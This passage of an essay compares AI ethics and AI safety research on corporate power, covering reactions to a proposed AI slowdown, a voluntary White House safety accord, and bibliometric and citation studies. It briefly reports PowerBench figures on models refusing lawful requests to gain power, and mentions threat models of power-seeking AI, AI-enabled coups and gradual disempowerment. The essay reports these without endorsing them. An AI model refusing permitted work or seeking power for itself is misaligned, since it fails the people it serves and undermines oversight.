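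People who agree that the companies are too powerful can therefore want opposite things from the state. CzechCrunch's *Je reálné zpomalení AI?* reports that David Sacks, one of Donald Trump's senior advisers on technology, told Anthropic and OpenAI that they had a "duopoly" on frontier AI. The AI Now Institute might have used the same word, but Sacks used it to argue that the two companies should slow down on their own if they wanted to, and not impose restrictions on everyone else.

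If only those two slowed down, Google, Meta and Chinese developers could catch up, which would probably reduce concentration. A rule that slowed everyone equally would keep the two leaders in front. Safety researchers still have a good reason to prefer the rule, because a rival that caught up might be less careful. But the rule would need to be combined with something else, such as competition enforcement or public computing power, to keep a temporary lead from becoming permanent.

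The Israeli news site ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף* reports that Altman said the companies needn't wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption, although they would need Washington's help with international coordination. It also reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported embedded evaluators, provided that a handful of bodies didn't control the oversight. According to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), Altman also delayed OpenAI's stock market listing until 2027. A private company faces less shareholder pressure but also has to disclose less to the public.

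The first reactions from Washington and Beijing supported keller_scholl's warning about governments. Ynet reported that Trump dismissed the dangers and said that whoever wins in AI wins. *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper close to the government, called Amodei's plan a Cold War method for holding China back.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page agreement on AI safety. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Under the agreement, each company should monitor what its models can do, have an internal team check those controls, work with an outside auditor, and appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the process. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

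None of the four measures concerns competition, ownership or the sale of AI to governments. Microsoft and Amazon, which together with Google control most of the world's AI computing capacity, attended the meeting but did not sign. The psychologist Gary Marcus noted in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* that the accord also left out the idea of a slowdown.

A former official of the American committee that reviews foreign investment examined the pact's wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls. They use the firmer "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The only firm commitment is therefore that six very large companies will write standards together. That could help safety, since they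 know the systems best, but it also lets the firms that most need supervision influence how they are supervised.

Opposition to the accord came from both sides, much as Futerman had hoped. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, who called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define their own oversight. Nautilus quotes Jeff Ladish, an AI safety advocate, who wrote that self-regulation isn't working. Some safety campaigners are also seeking public support. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe a new movement called Team Human, which demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

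A news search found no response to the pacing plan or the accord from the AI Now Institute or DAIR, though either may have commented elsewhere. The closest result was *Superintelligenz oder Hype?* (2026), a report by the German technology magazine t3n, in which Gebru and Bender warn against breathless claims that language models are close to superintelligence and will kill us all. Anyone who shares their view could see Amodei's warning about the internet as more hype. They might still join safety campaigners in demanding enforceable audits, but they would have little reason to support a slowdown justified by a danger they don't believe in.

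## What publication and citation data show about priority and credit

Individual texts can show that someone in AI ethics wrote early about the power of AI firms, but not how many colleagues shared the concern or whether safety researchers read their work. Three recent studies cover enough papers to help answer these questions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh labelled the risks and remedies in papers from both fields. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped who writes papers with whom. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify nearly every main-track paper that ten conferences accepted over six years.

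| Study | Sample | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 3,550 ethics and safety papers up to July 2025 | Risks, remedies and wording in titles and abstracts |
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 ethics and safety papers from 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | Co-authorship |
| Silva | 69,290 papers on all subjects from 10 conferences, 2020–2025 | Subjects, methods and kinds of evidence in titles and abstracts |

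None of these studies counts citations. They are therefore better evidence about what each field studied than about whom its authors credited.

### How much of AI ethics research is about power

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed 60 risks for AI ethics and 56 for AI safety. One of the researchers then read the title and abstract of every paper, in random order, and assigned each one up to three labels.

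| Risk | List | Times the label appears |
|---|---|---|
| Biased automated decisions | Ethics | 843 |
| Poor measures of fairness | Ethics | 319 |
| Gaps in liability and accountability | Ethics | 161 |
| Corporate capture of governance and regulation | Ethics | 75 |
| Mass collection of data | Ethics | 74 |
| Algorithmic management and surveillance of workers | Ethics | 22 |
| Accumulating risks to society | Safety | 114 |
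| Political destabilisation and AI-assisted coups | Safety | 20 |

The ethics counts add up to 4,140 labels, about half of which fall under discrimination, exclusion and toxic content. Corporate capture makes up 1.8 per cent. A broader count could add mass data collection, data brokers, worker surveillance, the abuse of data workers, and lost jobs and wages, which would bring the share to about 5 per cent. Including gaps in accountability would raise it to 9 per cent, but such gaps can arise as easily with many small suppliers as with one large one.

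Safety researchers paid even less attention to the subject in their papers. Coups and political destabilisation account for 20 of about 3,500 safety labels, or 0.6 per cent, and the list of safety labels has no entry for the power of AI firms.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the ethics papers' proposed remedies into 79 categories. The largest include finding the sources of bias (453 labels), measuring fairness (370) and designing systems with the communities they affect (290). No category covers competition law or public computing power, two of the remedies that most clearly separate critics of the industry from safety researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh settled the categories only after exploring the papers by computer, so a common proposal would probably have had its own category, though a rare one could have been placed under a broader heading.

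Silva found a similar pattern using a different method. Of 4,226 ethics papers, 42 per cent were mainly about fairness and discrimination and 23 per cent about privacy and surveillance. Silva has no category for corporate power, and even the group called "Participation & Power" (194 papers, or 4.6 per cent) consists of work on participatory design (94 papers), labour and data work (58), and perspectives from the Global South (42).

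Both sets of categories may hide some of the work on concentrated power. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their six broad ethics headings from a 2021 list of harms from language models, whose many authors include Birhane and Kasirzadeh. Such a list covers what a system does to people, but little about who owns it. A study of a delivery company's power over its drivers could easily be classified as worker surveillance. All the labels are also based on titles and abstracts, so they may miss an argument about power that an author makes only in the discussion at the end.

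Research on discrimination need not address the concentration of power, even though discrimination is arguably itself about power. A bank that rejects a loan application has power over the applicant, in Lazar's sense, but an applicant rejected because of bias has the same complaint whether the country has two banks or two hundred. Kalluri's advice to ask about power instead of fairness would also have been pointless if research on fairness had already been answering that question.

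Power, then, was a minor topic in AI ethics at the conferences. Bender and Gebru can truthfully say that it mattered to them, but this evidence contradicts the claim that the field as a whole put it at the centre.

### What the conferences may have turned away

Papers on power could be scarce because few people wrote them or because reviewers kept them out. Jacob Metcalf, who edited a special issue with Jenna Burrell, reported that some reviewers had told authors not to name power, which suggests the second explanation. Their issue appeared in the journal *First Monday*, which in 2024 published Gebru and Torres's paper on TESCREAL and a study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues of the culture of AI safety.

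If Metcalf is right, the counts understate how many researchers wanted to write about power. They would still describe the field fairly, because reviewers belong to the field too, and a field does not treat a subject as central if its reviewers ask authors to leave it out. But the evidence is one editor's memory of other people's reviews, and he was explaining why his own special issue had been necessary. Nobody has published a count of such reviews.

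Critics within the field have also published complaints about its blind spots. Silva cites *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, which Birhane and several colleagues presented at FAccT in 2022. In Silva's summary, they objected that AI ethics inherits from Western philosophy a habit of treating ethical concerns as speculative questions with theoretical answers that might apply everywhere. Abdalla and Abdalla had made a similar criticism two years earlier about fairness researchers' faith in technical solutions.

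Many of the critics' best texts also fall outside all three samples. Crawford's *Atlas of AI* is a book, Kalluri wrote for *Nature*, and the AI Now Institute publishes its own reports. The counts cover AI ethics as a conference field and leave out most critical technology research. The AI Now Institute has a much stronger claim than FAccT to have put power at the centre.

### How separate the two groups of authors are

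If safety and ethics researchers often worked together, it would be hard for safety researchers to say they had never heard of the ethics literature. Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how often the two groups collaborate. They searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove papers that used the words without being about the subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classed authors as safety or ethics if their papers matched terms from only one list, and as mixed if their papers matched terms from both.

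They then linked authors who had co-written papers, excluding anyone with only one paper in the collection. Their main result is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within one field. The figure is 73.5 per cent for safety authors and 68.2 per cent for ethics authors.

The overall figure is higher than both of its parts because a link between the two fields counts in each field's total but only once in the overall total. Suppose safety authors have 100 links with each other. If these are 73.5 per cent of all safety authors' links, about 36 more links go to ethics authors. If those 36 are 31.8 per cent of all ethics authors' links, there are about 77 links within ethics. In total, 177 of the 213 links, or 83.1 per cent, are within a field. The three figures fit together exactly when one counts only links between single-field authors, and the same calculation works for the paper network.

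The headline figure therefore seems to leave out every link to a mixed author, and mixed authors make up 51 per cent of the network. Among the remaining authors, about one link in six crosses between ethics and safety. The two groups are still more separate than chance would make them, but less so than "over 80 per cent" suggests. The mixed label also has a weakness, because an author could receive it just for using both "transparency", which is on the ethics list, and "interpretability", which is on the safety list.

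Co-authorship chains give a similarly moderate result. Within five steps, 23.6 per cent of pairs of safety authors are connected, compared with 16.9 per cent of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author. If the labels were random, the figure for mixed pairs would be 21.5 per cent. But only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics authors are connected within five steps, so ethics researchers are slightly further from each other than from safety researchers. Part of the apparent separation between the fields may be due to how scattered AI ethics is.

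Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure would be 53 per cent if field labels were assigned at random, so most of this concentration comes from a common feature of academic networks, in which a few people have very many co-authors.

Co-authorship data don't show who read whom. Researchers often cite strangers, and a student can learn a whole literature without co-authoring a paper with anyone in it. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because they regard citations as a noisy signal, and they acknowledge that it doesn't capture influence through reading. Their search terms also weren't designed to study this dispute. Neither list contains "concentration of power". The ethics list has "power asymmetry", while the safety list has "power-seeking",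 which in that literature usually refers to AI systems that seek power for themselves.

The author list of one large report is more direct evidence of contact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Silva cites, lists Hadshar and Tom Davidson, along with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. It also lists Kasirzadeh and Shalaleh Rismani, who helped write a list of the social harms of algorithms that Silva's ethics categories draw on. Contributors to a report with so many authors may never have discussed power with one another. From 2026, these safety researchers could hardly say they didn't know who worked in AI ethics, but their main texts on power had come out the year before.

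### Whether safety papers are becoming more like ethics papers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI safety and AI ethics papers grew more similar over time, as a critic might expect if one field had borrowed from the other. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists, and then compared the two fields year by year. Most of the movement came from safety papers approaching the average ethics paper.

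Several things other than borrowing could explain this. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound alike. Researchers in both fields have also turned to studying chatbots, which gives them a common vocabulary whether or not they read each other's work.

The areas of overlap don't help the renaming charge much either. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh highlight seven kinds of risk that both fields study:

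- AI systems that nobody can interpret or explain
- wrongly specified requirements
- unreliable benchmarks
- weak governance
- poor transparency about data
- changes in data over time
- malicious use

Concentrated power is not on the list. It could come up in papers on weak governance, but the safety papers on that topic are often about technical robustness and reliability, and the ethics papers are often about liability and accountability.

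Silva found that safety and ethics papers hardly converged on the harms themselves. The share of safety abstracts that mentioned any harm to people or social groups rose only from 10.6 per cent in 2020–2022 to 11.3 per cent in 2023–2025. Among ethics papers, it was 78 per cent over the whole period. Only 8.8 per cent of safety papers used the vocabulary of ethics to describe a harm. A computer can therefore rate two texts as increasingly similar even though one is about a model's outputs and the other is about the people who receive them.

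The studies also differ in what they count as safety research. Silva counts work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and puts the reliability of ordinary systems in a separate class. Roytburg and Miller include both. Silva compared the two classifications on papers that appear in both collections. The classifications matched for 81 per cent of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called ethics, but for only 27 per cent of the 1,882 they had called safety. Any statement about what "safety researchers" write therefore depends heavily on the definition.

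Silva's main subject is race. Following the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, Silva argues that AI safety treats one kind of person as representing all humanity. Silva stated in advance which results would count against this claim. None of the 2,182 safety abstracts named Black communities, and only three of the 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety. This is partly because the definitions assign most studies of social bias to ethics. Silva acknowledges this and relies on measures that don't depend on whether a paper is classed as safety or ethics, such as the words an author uses for the harm.

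The classification is reasonably sound. A second language model agreed with the first on 98 per cent of decisions about whether to keep a paper. After allowing for chance, the models agreed much less on whether ethics or safety was central to a paper (a kappa of 0.46). One author then checked 131 disagreements by hand and sided with the study's labels in 96. This check is useful but not independent, because the author had helped design the study. The co-author, Serena Oduro, works at Data & Society, as Metcalf does, so the study comes from one side of the dispute.

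Silva's growth figures matter more for credit. In 2020 the ten conferences accepted 318 ethics papers and 34 safety papers, which made AI ethics about nine times as large. By 2025 the counts were 1,213 and 1,282. About 85 per cent of the safety papers in the collection date from 2024 or 2025, after the main ethics texts on power had come out.

A safety researcher who started in 2024 can't excuse a missing citation by saying that the ethics texts were not yet available. Ignorance of those texts is a more plausible excuse, because many authors in a field that grows this fast are probably new to it, and newcomers tend to learn the literature their supervisors and colleagues already know. Sorokin blamed ignorance for most false discoveries in sociology, and AI safety in 2025 had the right conditions for such ignorance.

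### The remark about rediscovery

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn about "rediscovered" concepts when they describe four ways the two communities can deal with their disagreements: attacking each other, refusing to engage, working side by side on separate agendas, and seeking common problems while being open about differences. They associate rediscovery with working side by side. The warning isn't a finding, since they don't give an example or count any cases. They couldn't have counted cases from their data, because they analysed titles and abstracts but not reference lists.

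A critic would have to read the references by hand to establish even one case, and much of the relevant safety writing isn't in any of the three samples. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded blog posts, which rules out essays such as Futerman's. The other two studies would not have included Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours because it is a web page.

### Whom two safety texts on power cite

A reasonable rule is to count a reference if the work comes from AI ethics or critical technology research and deals with the power of the people or companies behind AI. This rule would include Ahmed and Wahed's study and exclude a paper on biased hiring.

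*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) is a good test case because its question sounds much like Kalluri's. It tests whether language models help some people gain power more readily than others. Martorell, Brau and colleagues wrote 576 requests and gave them to 24 models. In some requests, the user wants to gain power without taking it from anyone. In others, the user wants someone else to lose power, or wants to take it from them. None mentions an illegal or harmful method.

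On average, the models refused 3.1 per cent of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5 per cent of requests to weaken somebody else, and 23.6 per cent of requests to take another party's power. Refusals of this last kind of request rose from 13.8 per cent when the target was one person to 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society. The models were also less likely to help a user who claimed to be an AI agent.

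The paper by Martorell and colleagues is fairly clearly safety research, since five of its six authors belong to the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub. Its main text contains no reference that counts under the rule. When it discusses people who use AI to seize or concentrate power, it cites *AI-enabled coups* and Stead and Hobbs. Its definition of power draws on Stead and Hobbs and on a 1938 work by Bertrand Russell. Its reference list includes no work with Abdalla, Ahmed, Bender, Birhane, Crawford, Gebru, Kak or Kalluri as first author.

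The paper cites a good deal of research on bias, including studies of how models treat users of different nationalities and languages. It takes a method that AI ethics researchers would recognise and applies it to power, but doesn't mention the people in that field who had asked for research on power. It also cites Anthropic and OpenAI for statements that their models should not help to concentrate power illegitimately or erode civic participation, but it cites none of the scholars who studied those companies' power.

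The omission affects at least one claim. Martorell and colleagues call research on people who use AI to seek power "largely theoretical". That is fair to the two works they cite, but harder to say of Ahmed and Wahed's measurements or Rachel Thomas's cases of automated welfare systems. One could argue that neither the companies nor the welfare offices were seeking power in the relevant sense, but Martorell and colleagues don't discuss this.

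The missing citations are still more likely to be the result of negligence than of concealment. *PowerBench* is about what users can get a model to do, while most of the ethics texts are about who owns the models. Kalluri's article is the only close match. Martorell and colleagues disclose that they used AI tools to search the literature, and a tool that starts from recent safety papers may just find more of them, though the researchers remain responsible for the result.

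In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues credit the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz for the idea of concentrated power. When discussing the economy, they write that the existing debate often concerns AI's potential to concentrate power among a few people, and they cite a 2018 work by Korinek and Stiglitz. They distinguish that debate from their own concern, which is power passing to AI systems.

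Kulveit and colleagues don't present concentrated power as their discovery, which weakens the renaming charge in one respect. They credit the economists Korinek and Stiglitz, where a reader from AI ethics might have expected Whittaker or the AI Now Institute. Korinek and Stiglitz wrote before any of the main ethics texts of 2019 to 2023, so citing them is reasonable on dates alone. Kulveit and colleagues also say in a footnote that they don't intend to argue whether today's economies and states are ethical or just, which in their view removes much of the reason to cite AI ethics. This passage doesn't show how often the whole paper cites AI ethics, because the paper surveys related discussions elsewhere.

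Two texts are far too few to show whether the field as a whole leaves out the ethics literature. The references in *AI-enabled coups*, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and Hadshar's profile would need the same check, and they matter more because later authors learn the subject from these works, as *PowerBench* illustrates. If the standard works on AI and power leave out the ethics literature, a newcomer who cites only them will leave it out too.

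### References in the other direction

Critics of AI firms have not always cited safety researchers' work on power either. Silva's reference list includes Anthropic's research agenda, a paper on evaluating dangerous capabilities and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but no safety text mainly about concentrated power, such as *Gradual Disempowerment* or *AI-enabled coups*. Silva was writing about race, so this is weak evidence of neglect. The main ethics texts on power are no better evidence, because they predate both works. They could have cited Bostrom on the singleton or Dafoe's 2018 agenda, but these contained little about the firms the critics were studying. Some credit did pass between the two groups in 2020, when Ahmed and Wahed cited Bengio and used Amodei and Hernandez's figures.

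Roytburg and Miller are trying to bring the fields together, but their 58 references include neither *Gradual Disempowerment* nor Ahmed and Wahed, which would have represented the two literatures on power. The closest entry is a Brookings Institution article on why AI needs both competition and safety. They cite *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, but as a critique of longtermism, which is not the paper's subject.

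Silva makes a different kind of mistake by quoting Hinton's ranking of the dangers but leaving out what he said about urgency. Häggström had already complained about the same omission by Gebru and Torres.

Counting references would reveal neither problem, since both authors appear in the reference lists. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter would also have passed such a count, because it cited *Stochastic Parrots*.
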